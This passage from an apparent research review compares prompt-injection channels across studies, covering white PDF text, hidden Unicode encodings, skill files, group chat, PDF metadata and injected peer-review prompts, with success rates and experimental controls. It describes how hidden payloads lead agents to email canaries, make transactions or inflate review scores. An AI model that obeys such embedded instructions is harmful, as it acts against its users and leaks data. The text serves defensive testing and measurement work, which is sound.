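A model can also follow an instruction while hardly changing the summary. Verma and Yadav used two automatic measures of similarity alongside their manual labels. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps. SBERT cosine similarity converts each text to a vector and compares the vectors' directions, so texts with similar meanings score highly even if their wording differs.

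Suppose the clean summary has 100 words and the injected one is identical except for the added word "quartz". The longest shared sequence is 100 words, which covers all of the clean summary and 100 of the 101 words in the injected one. The usual ROUGE-L score, which balances these two fractions, is 2 × 100 ÷ (100 + 101), or about 0.995 out of 1. The summaries score as almost identical even though the attack fully succeeded. Two 100-word summaries of the clean page might share a sequence of only 50 words and score 0.5. Similarity scores can show how much an injection changed a text, but measuring the ASR requires checking whether the attacker's objective was met.

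The two outcomes are useful for different purposes. Someone worried about biased summaries may care about any influence, including a change of emphasis that no canary would detect, while comparing how often models obey hidden commands requires the stricter criterion. Because one outcome can occur without the other, there is no fixed way to convert Verma and Yadav's 29% into a rate of followed instructions.

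### White text and visible text in PDFs

*Kill-Chain Canaries* (Wang, 2026) directly compared hidden text with visible text, but in very few runs. The full study covers 950 runs and six routes by which an attack can enter a system of agents. A later version (Wang and Zhang, 2026) added some results and corrected others.

In the PDF test, one agent parses a document and writes a summary to a shared memory. A second agent reads the memory and sends a report by email. The payload contains a unique canary and an instruction to send a report to an unauthorised address. Wang recorded whether the canary appeared in the extracted text, the memory, the text the second agent read and the arguments of the email tool. The attack counts as successful only if the canary reaches the email tool, a stand-in that records calls within a closed test system.

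The visible version adds the payload to the document as ordinary text, while the hidden version places it over the page in white, one-point type. Wang ran each version three times per model, with the same model acting as both agents. The temperature was set to zero to make the model's output as predictable as possible. The results with no added defence were as follows.

| Model | Successes with visible text | Successes with white text | Where failed attacks stopped |
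|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat v3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | None failed |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | The second agent read the canary but did not send it |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | The first agent left the canary out of the memory |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | The first agent left the canary out of the memory |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | The first agent never opened the PDF |

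Wang and Zhang counted six white-text runs for Claude Sonnet across the two versions and found no canary in the memory. GPT-5-mini's zeros don't measure its resistance, because the model never called the parsing tool. Wang excluded it from further analysis of the PDF results.

Wang and Zhang conclude that white-text payloads "match or exceed" visible ones. The counts fit that description, but "exceed" depends on a single GPT-4o-mini run. That model followed the white-text payload in one of three runs and the visible one in none, and the 95% confidence intervals for those rates overlap widely, at about 6% to 79% and 0% to 56%. DeepSeek followed both versions every time and the Claude models followed neither, so their results can't show whether one version works better. Wang calls all the results in this part of the study pilot findings.

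Position could explain the difference for GPT-4o-mini. The parser, pypdf, extracted the white text before the document's abstract, whereas the visible text came after the original content. Wang suggests that the earlier position made the model more likely to comply. To separate the effects of position and visibility, a tester would need to try both visible and white text at both the start and the end of the document. Wang's test covers only two of these four combinations.

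The colour itself should have no effect when a model receives only the extracted text, because extractors usually discard colour. If the wording and position also match, the model receives the same text from either version of the document, and any difference in success rate must be due to chance. With HTML channels, however, a system that gives the model raw HTML also passes on the tags and attributes around the payload, which may affect how the model treats it.

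Wang's evidence that hidden text survives extraction is stronger than the comparison of success rates. White text appeared in the extracted text whenever an agent opened the file, so someone checking only the rendered page would have missed a payload that the agent received. This supports Wang's warning about relying on visual inspection, even if white text is no more persuasive to a model than visible text. A keyword filter on the shared memory reduced DeepSeek's successes from three out of three to none for both versions, as expected if both arrived as ordinary text.

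With visible text, GPT-4o-mini's result also depended heavily on which agent wrote the memory. GPT-4o-mini sent the canary in all three runs when DeepSeek wrote the memory, but in none of three when it wrote the memory itself. Wang suspects that DeepSeek copied the instruction word for word, while GPT-4o-mini paraphrased it less explicitly. The cause remains uncertain with so few runs, but changing the agent that wrote the memory had a larger effect than changing the colour of the text.

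Wang and Zhang also ran a small pilot with payloads in a PDF's keyword and subject fields. They report no successes in four runs on each of three models (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet), although pypdf extracted the fields. With only four runs per model, the 95% interval for the true success rate extends to 49%. The choice of models also limits what can be concluded, because GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet had overall success rates of only 3% and 0% in the main text experiments. The paper lists 16 pilot runs for audio and metadata together, but its descriptions of the two pilots add up to 20. Wang and Zhang call for a larger test before anyone draws conclusions about the safety of metadata.

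### Why the three studies do not give one ranking

Some of the rates are similar but not directly comparable, because they measure different events. Hidden spans succeeded in 34.0% of cases in OpenRAG-Soc, Verma and Yadav's mixture of HTML techniques changed 29.3% of Llama's summaries, and white PDF text succeeded in 33% of runs on GPT-4o-mini.

| | OpenRAG-Soc | Verma and Yadav | *Kill-Chain Canaries* PDF test |
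|---|---|---|---|
| User task | Answer a question from retrieved passages | Summarise a web page | Summarise a PDF and send a report |
| What counts as success | The model follows the instruction, according to an automatic judge | The summary shows the injection's influence, according to a person | The canary appears in the arguments of the email tool |
| Runs behind each channel rate | Not stated | Not stated for each technique | 3 per model |
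| Visible version of the payload | Included, but no rates | None | Tested in a different position |

A payload that has to pass through two agents and trigger an email has more chances to fail than one that only has to influence a summary. If a channel scores 30% in both tests, its payload probably had to be more effective in the email test. The tests also use different payload wording, and each system can lose the payload at different steps before the model reads it.

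The choice of model alone could move a channel from one end of a ranking to the other. White text in PDFs succeeded in all of DeepSeek's runs and none of the Claude models' runs, a gap of 100 percentage points, while the five channels in OpenRAG-Soc differ by at most 24.4 points. White text would rank far above hidden spans if the ranking used DeepSeek's rate, but below ARIA labels if it used the Claude models' rate.

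Statistical adjustment cannot solve this because the studies have no test in common. If all three had tested hidden spans with the same model, payload and objective, researchers could have used the results to estimate how much the rest of each study's setup raises or lowers its rates. Without such a test, a difference between two studies' rates could come from the channel, the model, the task or the definition of success.

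## How do success rates differ between channels in tool-using agents?

An agent reads outside content through some tools and acts through others, for example by sending an email. The channel can therefore also determine which tool delivers the payload and how the agent's software labels it for the model. In August 2026, a security group at the Chinese technology company Tencent compared 16 channels in a single agent. *A.I.G Red Team's DeepSeek Harness test* (Tencent Zhuque Lab, 2026) announced the main results, and *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave the method and the tables.

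### How the DeepSeek Harness test worked

DeepSeek Harness is an open-source framework for building agents. It sends context to a model, runs the tools the model calls, and adds their results to the context. Ying and colleagues ran the real framework with one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but supplied their own tools. Six source tools returned web pages, documents, emails, search results, chat messages and skills (reusable instruction files for a type of task). Eight other tools, called sinks, stood in for tools that take actions such as sending email, running commands and transferring money. Each sink recorded the call and returned an invented result, so the test recorded only attempted actions.

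The test combined each of 16 channels with two modes and 35 objectives, giving 1,120 cases. Thirty-two objectives required an action, and three only required the agent to print a canary. Ying and colleagues wrote each case in 13 wordings, one plain and 12 reworked, and ran each version once, for 14,560 runs in total. Every channel had 455 runs in each mode (35 × 13), with the same objectives and wordings, so no channel could look more effective because it carried stronger payloads.

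In file mode, the software built a file in the channel's format, such as a spreadsheet or a PDF with metadata, and extracted the text for the model. Text mode used a text imitation of the file instead.

The table shows the percentage of runs that succeeded, sorted by the change from text mode to file mode. The rates come from a rule-based judge, whose overall rate of 5.6% was close to the 5.3% from a language-model judge.

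| Channel | Text mode | File mode |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden Unicode | 0.0 | 25.5 |
| Transaction records | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Documents | 5.5 | 7.3 |
| Skills | 14.3 | 16.0 |
| Spreadsheets | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| Markdown | 1.8 | 2.9 |
| Translation | 7.9 | 8.8 |
| Structured data | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| Code comments | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Email headers | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Log files | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Web pages | 5.1 | 4.4 |
| Configuration files | 4.6 | 2.4 |
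| PDF metadata | 6.4 | 3.3 |
| Calendar events | 7.7 | 4.2 |
| Chat messages | 9.5 | 1.3 |
| **All channels** | **5.1** | **6.2** |

Every channel produced some successes, which fits Tencent Zhuque Lab's claim that the risk is not concentrated at a single entry point. But skills in both modes and hidden Unicode in file mode together account for 31% of the successes and only 9% of the runs.

Whether a person can see a channel is a poor guide to its success rate in this test. Most of these channels are visible to anyone who opens the content. The clearest exceptions are hidden Unicode, PDF metadata and email headers (mail programs don't display most headers). In file mode, hidden Unicode has the highest success rate in the table, while PDF metadata and email headers, at 3.3% each, have lower rates than ordinary documents.

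### One channel explains the lead of file mode

File mode has the higher average, which might suggest that real files are generally more dangerous than text imitations. This can be checked by multiplying each published rate by 455, which gives the number of successes in each channel and mode. The successes add up to 370 in text mode and 449 in file mode, which together match the total of 819 that Ying and colleagues report.

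Hidden Unicode contributed 116 of the 449 successes in file mode and none in text mode. Without it, 15 channels remain, with 6,825 runs in each mode:

- **Text mode:** 370 ÷ 6,825 = 5.4%
- **File mode:** 333 ÷ 6,825 = 4.9%

The order therefore reverses, and text mode leads. But this lead also depends on a single channel, chat messages, which succeeded 43 times in text mode and six times in file mode. With chat messages also excluded, the other 14 channels have 327 successes in each mode, or 5.1%. Seven of the 14 succeeded more often in file mode, four succeeded more often in text mode, and three did equally well in both.

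These results show no general advantage for either mode. Ying and colleagues note that the overall difference does not hold for every channel, and they conclude only that an attacker can exploit the form in which content arrives. The practical lesson is to test each channel in the mode that the real system uses. A team that tested only in text mode would have missed hidden Unicode altogether and ranked chat messages second, although they come last in file mode.

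Ying and colleagues do not explain the drop in success rate for chat messages. The extraction step may have lost some payloads, or the model may have refused more of them. Their judge recorded whether each payload reached the model, but they report the results only by mode. The smaller differences between modes deserve little weight, because Ying and colleagues ran each combination only once and report no confidence intervals.

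### What did the model receive from the hidden-Unicode files?

In text mode, the model did not act on any of the 455 payloads in hidden Unicode. In file mode it acted on 116, although the objectives and wordings were the same. The model must have received different input in the two modes, most likely because of the extraction step.

Ying and colleagues say their software extracts "the model-visible material" in file mode, but they don't say whether it passes on the invisible characters unchanged or converts them to ordinary letters. If it converts them, the model received a readable instruction, and the 25.5% rate is for readable text that started out hidden. A product whose parser passes on the characters unchanged might then have a rate near the 0.0% of text mode. If the software passes them on unchanged, the model can interpret invisible characters under some conditions, and the tester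 needs to find out what those conditions are.

Conversion to readable text would not by itself explain the high rate, because documents also deliver readable text and their rate in file mode was 7.3%, less than a third as high. Perhaps the extractor returned the decoded instruction without the surrounding document, leaving the model little else to read. The two channels may also have used different source tools.

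A tester could settle the question by sending a harmless canary through both modes and printing the exact text that reaches the model. Tencent has published code for the test, and its traces include each tool's output, so the group could check its existing runs.

Ying and colleagues recommend that cleaning software expose hidden Unicode. This would help a filter or human reviewer spot an attack, but converting the hidden characters to readable text and passing that text to the model could make the attack work. Removing the characters, as the cleaning step in OpenRAG-Soc did, avoids this risk.

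### Skills, tools and objectives

Skills are the only channel with a high rate in both modes. Ying and colleagues also report rates by source tool, including 15.2% for the tool that loads skills. This is the average of the two rates for the skills channel, so the tool appears to have delivered nothing else. The results therefore can't separate the effect of the file from the effect of the tool. The purpose of the content may matter too, because an agent is supposed to follow the instructions in a skill. A tester could separate these effects by delivering the same skill file through the document reader and an ordinary document through the skill loader.

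The same problem affects other comparisons because 16 channels shared six source tools. A difference in success rates between web pages and email headers, for example, could come from the format, the tool or the request that led the agent to use that tool.

The channel rates also combine two kinds of objective. According to the language-model judge, attacks succeeded in 35.7% of runs that only required a canary and in 2.5% of runs that required an action. Canary objectives make up 39 of the 455 runs for each channel and mode. In 27 of the 32 combinations of channel and mode, there were 39 or fewer successes, so canaries alone could account for all of them, and the table does not show that any of these combinations led to a completed action.

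Hidden Unicode in file mode had 116 successes. Only 39 runs were canary runs, so at least 77 of those successes must have been actions with the attacker's arguments, or at least 18.5% of the 416 runs that required an action. Whatever the extraction step did, the injections did much more than add stray words to an answer.

The choice of wordings also affects every channel's rate. In text mode, the rates for the 13 wordings range from 0.2% to 16.6%, slightly wider than the range across channels. The most successful wording makes it look as if the agent has already finished its task. Only three of the 12 reworked versions did better than the plain one in text mode. If Ying and colleagues had used only those three, most channels would probably have had higher rates, and the order of the channels might have changed. The published tables give rates for each wording and each channel, but not for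 each combination, so readers can't tell from them which wordings work best in which channels.

### pikit makes the parts interchangeable

In September 2026, Tencent's group released *pikit* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit for testing combinations of wording, channel and defence, each of which is a separate software component. The wording component turns an objective into a payload. The channel component places the payload in a host document and returns either text or a file. The defence component changes the prompt before the model receives it. Another program runs every combination the tester lists and saves the prompts, the agent's actions and the verdicts.

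With this design, a tester could write one request for the word "quartz" and place it in a web page, a spreadsheet and a PDF's metadata without rewriting it. The toolkit includes 13 wordings, 16 channels and nine prompt-based defences. Any new channel works with all the existing wordings and defences straight away.

Separate components make it easier to match payloads across channels, but a channel can still alter the payload it carries. For example, the email-header component joins a payload's lines into one because a header field has to fit on a single line. A payload that relies on line breaks, such as one that imitates separate conversation turns, would reach the model in a different form than it would in a document. The tester should therefore compare the text that comes out of each channel as well as the text that goes in.

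Ying and colleagues used *pikit* to test nine defences on pi, an open-source coding agent, with a model they do not name. They selected the nine combinations of wording, channel and mode with the highest success rates in an earlier screening and used each with all 35 objectives, which gave 315 attacks. They planned to run every attack against each defence and compare each run with an undefended run of the same attack. Of the 2,835 planned pairs, 2,832 finished.

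The success rate was 6.00% without a defence and 1.69% with one, a relative reduction of 71.8%. A strength of this test is that each defence faced the same attacks. The two best defences tell the model which instructions take priority, and one attack succeeded against each. The two worst mark off the outside text or surround it with reminders of the task, and ten attacks succeeded against each.

The 6.00% is based on far fewer attacks than the number of pairs suggests. The same 315 undefended runs appear to serve as the comparison for all nine defences, and only 19 of them were successes, so all the estimated reductions depend on those 19.

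The way the group chose the nine combinations also limits the conclusions, because when a tester picks the highest rates from many small tests, some are high by luck. Thirteen wordings, 16 channels and two modes give 416 combinations. Suppose each has a true success rate of 1%, and a tester tries each with 35 objectives. The nine best results would together contain about 20 successes in 315 runs, or 6%. If the tester then added a defence that had no effect and ran the same nine again, about three attacks would succeed, or 1%, and the defence would appear to have prevented most of the attacks.

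This example shows how large the effect can be, but it may not describe what happened with *pikit*. The bias arises only if the undefended runs in the comparison were also used to choose the combinations, and the paper is unclear about this. The gap between one remaining success and ten also suggests that some defences worked better than others. Rerunning the undefended attacks after the selection could remove the doubt. Even then, the 71.8% would apply only to those nine combinations, and a defence that works well against them might do little in another channel. The toolkit is suited to comparing channels, but the paper reports no success rates by channel.

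### LivePI varies the surface along with the user's request

In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) tested OpenClaw, an agent that can use a person's email, chat applications and files. They installed it on a virtual machine with real test accounts and a cryptocurrency wallet with a small balance. Each test case combines a surface (the place where the agent encounters the payload), an attack technique and a malicious goal. Seven surfaces, 12 techniques and five goals allow 420 combinations, but many are not feasible, and the benchmark contains 169.

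A language-model judge scored the attacks. When an attack's goal involved sending email, making transactions or changing settings, Zhao and colleagues also checked for those effects. The table gives success rates as percentages and combines WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack as group chat. A Gist is a short public page on GitHub, in this case a programming tutorial.

| Model | Group chat | Repository links | Local documents | Email | Gist | All cases |
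|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 100 | 30 | 12 | 20 | **29.6** |
| GLM-5 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 6 | 0 | **27.8** |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 100 | 100 | 34 | 20 | 0 | **27.2** |
| Kimi K2.5 | 100 | 100 | 12 | 6 | 0 | **16.6** |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 50 | 0 | 2 | 0 | **10.7** |
| *Number of cases per model* | 15 | 4 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 169 |

Attacks through group chat always succeeded, even when the attacker had no permission to message the agent privately. Zhao and colleagues inspected OpenClaw's code and found that it gave group messages the same role label as messages from the agent's owner, while tool content had a separate label. They describe this as one of the main causes.

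The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by changing the label. Group chat differed from the other surfaces in two more ways. The attacker addressed the agent directly and stated the goal, a technique the benchmark uses nowhere else. There was also no separate user task, so the attacker's message was the only request. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell found that style can matter more than role tags, which is a reason to doubt that the label alone produced the 100% success rate. Delivering the same chat messages under the tool label would show how much the label contributes.

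The rates for local documents, email and Gists are easier to compare because all three were tested with the same ten techniques and five goals. Across the five models, attacks succeeded in 25% of cases with local documents, 9% with email and 4% with Gists. Gemini 3.1 Pro, however, followed more injections from Gists than from email.

However, the user's request also differed between surfaces. For the local document, the user asked the agent to complete the items on a to-do list in order, and the payload was in that list. For email, the agent had to check five recent messages and reply, and for the Gist, it had to follow the setup steps in a tutorial. An extra item on a to-do list is closer to what the user requested than an unrelated instruction at the end of a tutorial. The success rate for local documents might be much lower if the agent only had to summarise the list.

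The overall rate depends heavily on how many cases use each channel. Claude Opus 4.6 failed in 18 of 169 cases: 15 in group chats, two in repositories and one in email. Its failure rate was 0.7% in the 150 cases with documents, email and Gists, compared with 10.7% overall. With a larger share of chat cases, its overall rate would have been much higher.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they report no repeated runs or confidence intervals, and that four repository cases are too few for a precise rate. They tested a defence that checks prompts and tool calls, which reduced GPT-5.3-Codex's rate to zero. The defence included seven rules for resources in the benchmark, such as crypto wallets and firewall settings, and they do not claim that it would protect other systems.

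*LivePI* offers little evidence about hidden text. Group messages are visible to everyone in the chat, and the to-do list is a plain text file. The Gist payloads were in places such as footnotes and code comments, where a person could overlook them but would see them by reading the whole page.

### INFUSE records the surface but does not compare surfaces

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents a much larger benchmark for agents that work through a computer's command line. It combines 40 tasks, such as fixing bugs and setting up software, with 56 attack scenarios. The tests covered 19 models and produced 41,824 runs with attacks, 26,220 of them without a defence. A scenario can place its payload in a file name, the contents of a file, a configuration file, the output of a command or an archive. The software labels each thing the agent reads as one of 12 types of surface, such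 as an error message or a log.

These labels could show how each payload reached the agent, but the paper doesn't give success rates for each surface. It reports an average success rate of 19.6% across models, with individual models ranging from 3.2% to 41.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate, but its runs often ended early because they reached a spending limit, so that rate is not good evidence of resistance. Rates for individual tasks range from 4.6% for an image-processing task to 51.6% for a technical-writing task.

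Nguyen and colleagues released the recorded runs, so another team could calculate success rates by surface. Those rates would not be a fair comparison, because each scenario specifies where its payload can go, and the software runs the scenario only on tasks that have a suitable place. For example, if most payloads in configuration files were meant to make the agent change a setting slightly, while most in command output were meant to make it reveal a private key, configuration files might have a higher success rate simply because their objectives were easier. The benchmark also provides little evidence about the effect of position within a file, since 50 of the 56 scenarios add the payload at the end.

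Nguyen and colleagues found that models that take more steps on ordinary tasks tend to have higher attack success rates, with a correlation of about 0.50. Within a single model, however, the correlation between the number of steps and attack success is about zero, so making an agent take fewer steps might not protect it. They also examined five tasks chosen for their high attack success rates and found that all five told the agent to read certain material. They had no matching group of tasks with low rates, so they present this as a description and not as an explanation.

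Nguyen and colleagues' defence test has a similar limit to the one in *pikit*. They used tasks on which attacks often succeed, because a defence can lower the success rate only where attacks would otherwise work. The average success rate without a defence was 58.2% on this subset, about three times the rate on the full benchmark. Adding explicit warnings to the prompt reduced it to 14.3%. They say that readers should not assume the same reduction across the whole benchmark.

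They also tested whether attacks that succeed in one agent work in another. They took 456 combinations of task and attack that had succeeded in Mini-SWE-Agent, the simple agent used for the main tests, and ran them with the same models in two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI. Only 102 (22.4%) succeeded again. The software around a model can therefore greatly affect the result, although some of the drop may come from choosing attacks that had already succeeded once. Rerunning the 456 combinations in Mini-SWE-Agent would show how many fail without any change of agent.

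## What must stay fixed for a fair comparison between channels?

*LivePI* changed the user's request along with the channel, and Ying and colleagues delivered skills through a tool that seems to have carried nothing else. A difference in success rates could therefore have come from the channel, or from the request in the first test and the tool in the second. A matched design changes only the channel. To compare comments with alt text, for example, a tester would make two copies of the tomato page, put the same request for the word "quartz" in a comment in one and in alt text in the other, and have the same summariser condense both.

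### What to hold constant, and why

| Keep the same | Reason |
|---|---|
| User task | The same text can be irrelevant to one request and part of the job in another |
| Host document | Its length and content affect whether the payload arrives and how much it influences the answer |
| Payload | Some wordings succeed far more often than others |
| Objective | Adding a word to a summary is easier to bring about than sending an email |
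| Position | Models can respond differently to text at the start, middle and end |
| Number of copies | Each copy is another chance to get through parsing and retrieval |
| Model | Models differ in what they can decode and what they will follow |
| Tools | A tool may let the model read or act on text that it otherwise could not |
| System prompt | It may warn against embedded instructions or explain how to read them |
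| Defence | A defence may block one channel and leave another open |

Some of the best measurements of these effects come from tests of AI-written peer reviews, which used one hidden PDF channel throughout and varied other things. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) had 12 models review 898 conference papers. They modified a font so that a reader saw an ordinary line, such as a copyright notice, while the extracted text contained a request for a positive review. For each model, they counted how many of the papers that scored below 8 out of 10 without the injection scored higher with it.

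The choice of papers made a large difference. With the same payload, channel and rating scale, GPT-4o-mini raised its score for 91.9% of the low-scoring papers from the 2023 ICLR conference but only 25.8% of those from 2025. A tester who put white text in the 2023 papers and metadata in the 2025 papers could find a gap of 66 percentage points between two equally effective channels. The model also mattered, since GPT-5.4 raised its score for 8.0% of its low-scoring 2023 papers, although these were not exactly the same papers as GPT-4o-mini's.

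The user's request can also determine the result. In an informal test reported in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025), hidden prompts had no effect when the user explicitly asked for critical comments. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (Zhu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the request matters even without an attack. GPT-5-mini gave 66% of clean ICLR papers a score of 8 with basic instructions, 50% with reference papers added as a standard for each score, and 7% with instructions to be a tough reviewer.

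Zhu and colleagues also tested different objectives. A general request for praise raised the average score from 6.86 to 7.21 but never produced a 10. When the payload asked specifically for a 10, GPT-5-mini gave one in 30% of cases. The wording changed along with the objective, as it often does, so a fair comparison of channels should use the same payloads and objectives in each.

The parser and the input format also need to stay the same. With the same injections, Khodayari and colleagues got a higher success rate from plain text than from HTML. A single parser may keep alt text and drop comments, and a file-mode comparison should include that difference. But a tester who used one parser for comments and another for alt text would be comparing two parsers as well as two channels.

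Li and colleagues point out that companies update their hosted models, so the same test may give slightly different results later. If a team tests all its comments in March and all its alt texts in May, an update in April could look like an effect of the channel. Running the channels in a mixed order over the same period avoids this problem. Each host page should also appear once in every channel, so that the tester can compare results page by page with a paired test.

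### Do position and repetition matter?

Zhu and colleagues tested a request for a positive review at four positions in each of 1,441 papers. GPT-5-mini gave a score of 8 to 62.7% of papers with the request at the top of the first page, 59.2% with it in the middle and 61.1% with it on the last page. They interpret this as a U-shaped effect, in which models pay most attention to the beginning and end of a document. The difference between the first page and the middle is 3.5 percentage points, or about 50 papers. If the two conditions had used separate sets of papers, the 95% margin of error for that difference would be about 3.6 points. Both conditions used the same papers, so a paired analysis might be more precise, but the study doesn't report one.

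Li and colleagues, a team with several of the same members, found a much larger effect in Gemini-3-Flash. With the request at the bottom of the paper, the score rose for 91.1% of low-scoring ICLR 2023 papers, and every other position had a clearly weaker effect. Their main experiment put the request at the beginning, and the score rose for 73.3% with the same model and conference. The 91.1% matches 72 out of 79 papers, so the sample was probably small.

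Torrielli, Locci and colleagues (2026) found the opposite effect in *How to get your paper accepted by an AI reviewer*. In 5,600 runs on ChatGPT and Gemini, payloads near the start of the paper consistently had more influence. The study tested five families of payload in three positions, according to Search Engine Journal's *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years*, so the pattern does not depend on one wording.

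The three tests used different models, payloads and measures of success, any of which could explain the disagreement. All three showed some effect of position, but their results don't provide a general correction for comparing a payload at the end of a page with one at the start. The tester therefore has to put the payload in the same position in every channel or test every channel at several positions. The second option takes more runs but shows whether the channels' ranking depends on position.

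A payload's position should be measured in the text that reaches the model, because extraction can move the payload. In Wang's PDF test, white text laid over the page appeared before the abstract in the extracted text. Metadata has no position on the page, and an extractor may put it first, put it last or omit it. The tester can check where the extractor puts the hidden payload and place the visible version at the same point.

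Delivering the payload outside the document is a larger change than moving it within the document. In *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), a study of AI-generated compliance documents, injections succeeded 57.0% of the time when they were in the source document and 73.2% when they were added to the end of the prompt. For payloads that tried to override the model's instructions, the rates were 37% and 58%. A text-mode test that appends the payload to the prompt is therefore a poor substitute for testing a document that contains it.

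Repeating the request had little effect in the peer-review tests. Zhu and colleagues found average scores of 7.29, 7.27, 7.26 and 7.25 with three, five, seven and nine copies. Between 908 and 935 papers scored 8 in these conditions, compared with 903 for a single copy on the first page. Li and colleagues tried one to nine copies on Gemini-3-Flash and also found no steady increase.

These results apply to a model that reviews a given paper. A system that retrieves five chunks from a large collection differs because nine copies in nine chunks have more chances to be retrieved than one copy. A parser can also add copies by accident, for example by outputting an image description as both alt text and a caption. The tester should count the copies in the extracted text and keep that number equal across channels.

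### Three controls

The clean control is the same run without the payload, and it shows how often the outcome would have happened anyway. In *Publish to Perish* (2025), GPT-4o reviewed papers in which authors had hidden requests for praise. The model gave very high ratings even without the hidden text, so a high rating was no evidence that the request had worked. A canary such as "quartz" avoids most of this problem because the word would rarely appear in a review without the payload.

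A single clean run may not be enough if the tester uses it to choose the cases. Li and colleagues analysed only papers that scored below 8 in the clean run. Some of those papers may have scored low by chance, and a second clean review might have rated them higher without any injection. They set the temperature to zero, which reduces this variation but does not always remove it in hosted models. GPT-5.4's scores rose for only 8.0% of papers, so chance could account for much of the apparent effect. A second clean run on the same papers would show how much of it was due to chance.

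The visible control puts the same payload in plain visible text at the same place. Without it, a low success rate for a hidden channel could mean either that the channel is weak or that the payload would fail in any channel.

A third control, the *format control*, has the channel's formatting or characters but no instruction. It could be a code or document comment about the weather or, for invisible characters, a string of the same kind and length that encodes nothing. In Li and colleagues' test, the injected papers had both a special font and an extra visible line, while the clean papers had neither. A format control would include the font and the line but no request for a positive review. It would show whether the unusual formatting changes the reviews by itself, perhaps by corrupting the text or causing the model to treat the paper as suspicious.

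Suppose a team runs four versions of the tomato page 200 times each.

| Version | Summaries with "quartz" | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Clean control | 0 | 0% |
| Format control, with a harmless comment | 0 | 0% |
| Payload in a comment | 24 | 12% |
| Visible control | 60 | 30% |

The payload works, but putting it in a comment lowers its success rate by 18 points. The team could check the logs of the extracted text to see whether the parser lost some of the comments or the model followed them less often. If the visible control had also scored 12%, hiding the payload would have made no measurable difference. If the visible control had scored zero, the team would need to find out why the comment did better, starting with whether the two payloads reached the model in the same form.

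### Two meanings of "the same payload"

Two testers who both say they used the same payload in every channel may mean different things. One may have matched the text before the channel encoded it, and the other may have matched the text that the parser outputs. These texts are usually the same for white text in a PDF, but they may differ greatly for invisible characters.

*Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) hid short instructions with two encodings. The zero-width encoding writes each letter as eight binary digits, using one invisible character for 0 and another for 1. The tag encoding replaces each letter with a single invisible counterpart. A 12-character instruction becomes 96 characters in the zero-width encoding but 12 in the tag encoding.

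A tester who matches the text before encoding measures the effect of hiding a given sentence in each channel. The length that encoding adds then counts as part of the channel's effect, as does any resulting increase in the risk that a length limit or chunk boundary cuts the payload. To test whether the model responds differently to the same words from different places, the tester can match the text after extraction instead, provided the parser returns readable words. If it passes on 96 invisible characters, no plain-text version can match them, and the tester can compare only the original sentences.

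Testers should say whether they matched the text across channels before encoding or after extraction, and give its length at both stages. Ying and colleagues matched it before encoding, so their two very different success rates for hidden Unicode are hard to interpret without an example of the extracted text.

### What did Reverse CAPTCHA measure?

Graves wrote 30 trivia questions, each with a correct answer and a hidden instruction to give a different one. The test had nine schemes: a control with no hidden text and eight combinations of the two encodings with four conditions. In the first condition, the system prompt gave no hint. In the second, it identified the invisible characters and said they encoded an instruction. The third added the full decoding rules, and the fourth kept those rules and made the hidden instruction more forceful.

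Five models answered the questions with and without a tool for running Python code. Most experimental conditions had 90 outputs, three for each question, and there were 8,308 outputs in total. An output counted as compliant if it contained the hidden answer but not the correct one. The table gives compliance rates as percentages. The first two columns of figures combine both encodings, the last two combine runs with and without the tool, and all four combine every level of hint.

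| Model | Without tool | With tool | Zero-width | Tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8 | 49.2 | 27.5 | 22.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7 | 51.1 | 18.2 | 43.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9 | 71.2 | 41.5 | 55.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1 | 20.6 | 20.6 | 0.1 |

These averages combine very different conditions, because six of the eight encoded schemes included hints. Without hints or the tool, no model complied more than 1.1% of the time with either encoding. With the tool alone, compliance ranged from 0% to 11%. With both, some rates came close to 100%, and Claude Opus 4 followed the instructions in tag characters every time when the system prompt identified the characters. The models often wrote a short program to decode the characters, which is much easier for them than reading them directly.

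The near-100% rates measure whether a model can decode the text when told to. A passive attacker, who controls only a web page or document, can't add decoding rules to the system prompt, which the developer writes. A model that receives such rules also has good reason to think the developer wants it to decode the text. Graves therefore interprets the hinted results as a measure of capability and the unhinted ones as a measure of spontaneous susceptibility. The hinted results would be relevant to an attacker who can also influence the prompt, for example through a tool description.

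Even the unhinted rate doesn't quite measure indirect injection, because Graves put the invisible characters between the first two words of the user's question. The payload was therefore part of the user's own message and never passed through a parser. The models' low rates without help probably reflect difficulty in decoding, since the tool and hints raised them so much. But Graves had no visible control, a plain-text version of the instruction that would show how often the models comply when they don't have to decode it.

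Which encoding worked better depended on the model, so a ranking based on one model would be wrong for the other. Given the tool and hints, GPT-5.2 followed about 70% of zero-width payloads and almost no tag payloads, while Claude Opus 4 followed tag payloads more often than zero-width ones. Graves suggests that OpenAI's and Anthropic's tokenisers may represent these characters differently.

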